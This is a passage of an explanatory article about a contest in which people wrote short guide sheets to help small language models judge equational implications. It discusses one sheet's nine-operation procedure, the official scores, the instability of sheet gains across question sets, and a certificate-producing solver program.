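Without help, the cheap models got about half the questions right, no better than guessing. Tao reported at the launch that a suitable sheet raised this to about 55% to 60%.

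*Birkhoff in 8.7 KB*, by the entrant Debtirtha Saha, describes a purely mechanical approach. The sheet lists nine simple operations, each with a quick test for whether a law holds. For example, one operation always returns the first of its two inputs. A law holds for it exactly when both sides start with the same letter, so x = x * y passes and x * y = y * x fails, which proves that the first law does not imply the second. When asked whether one law implies another, the model should check all nine operations, answer "false" if any of them satisfies the first law but not the second, and otherwise answer "true".

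In the official Stage 1 results, this sheet averaged 57.7% accuracy across three models and three difficulty levels, ranking 85th of 1,061.

| Model | Normal | Hard | Extra hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77.8% | 74.0% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0% | 56.5% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.0% | 51.0% | 65.8% |

Gemma, the smallest model, did best on the extra-hard questions. A tendency to answer "false" may explain this better than Saha's suggestion that Gemma followed the procedure more faithfully than the other models. The organisers reported that Gemma's F1 score, which is low if a model misses most of the true implications, was only 13.3% on the normal questions. If half of those were true, as in the public practice set, Gemma must have answered "false" about 95% of the time. A model that carried out the procedure correctly would never answer "false" to a true implication.

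Another contestant, Cázares (2026), reports in *Less Is More* that he wrote more than 40 sheets over five weeks, but that his attempts to improve them soon stopped raising the score. GPT-OSS answered 59.75% of 400 hard questions correctly without a sheet and 79.25% with the sheet that did best in full-scale testing. The longest sheet was among the worst. On a small sample, three of his four sheets based on mathematical theory scored 58% to 62%, below the 68% he gave for the model without a sheet. When he merged a sheet that was good at spotting true implications with one that was good at spotting false ones, the merged sheet scored close to their average.

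Even the gain from his best sheet disappeared in the organisers' own test on the same type of question, where the model scored 55.5% with the sheet and 56.3% without it. Other contestants' sheets were also unreliable, including one that scored 99.0% on one set of hard questions and 56.3% on another. Only one of the 13 sheets with official scores on both sets exceeded 65% on each.

Cázares concludes that the models were sorting questions by their surface features and that a sheet mostly changes the cutoff they use. One contestant's sheet supports this, since it used features such as the number of variables, with no algebra, and scored 80% and 59% on the two sets. But he also mentions an unpublished sheet based on theory that reportedly reached about 70% on all three models. The plateau may also be specific to these models, which were far from the strongest available in 2026.

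Stage 2 of the competition requires a proof or a counterexample that Lean accepts, so a correct guess alone earns no credit. Ma, Zhang and Cázares (2026), in *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication*, wrote a program that solved all 1,889 public questions without using a language model. It uses fixed methods to search for counterexamples and proofs, and unlike Saha's sheet, it never treats a failure to find a counterexample as evidence that an implication is true. The program is about 19 times as long as the longest permitted sheet. They needed to understand the subject to write the program, which a computer can run without that understanding.

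### Does a better score mean understanding?

Stage 1 counted only correct answers, so it could not distinguish understanding from a good procedure. The abilities Avigad describes suggest ways to test for the difference. After a model has used the nine operations successfully, an examiner could ask it to find a tenth that settles a question the others can't, or give it laws with two operations instead of one. A model that had only learned to fill in the table would probably fail. The large drops in scores between sets of similar questions suggest that many sheets did not convey even a reliable procedure.

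A mathematician might get more from the same sheet. Someone who knows algebra could see from Saha's list why such simple operations refute so many implications, and could then invent other operations. Tao hoped that the best sheets would capture techniques people could use on other problems. Testing that would mean giving students the sheets and then setting them problems the sheets do not cover.
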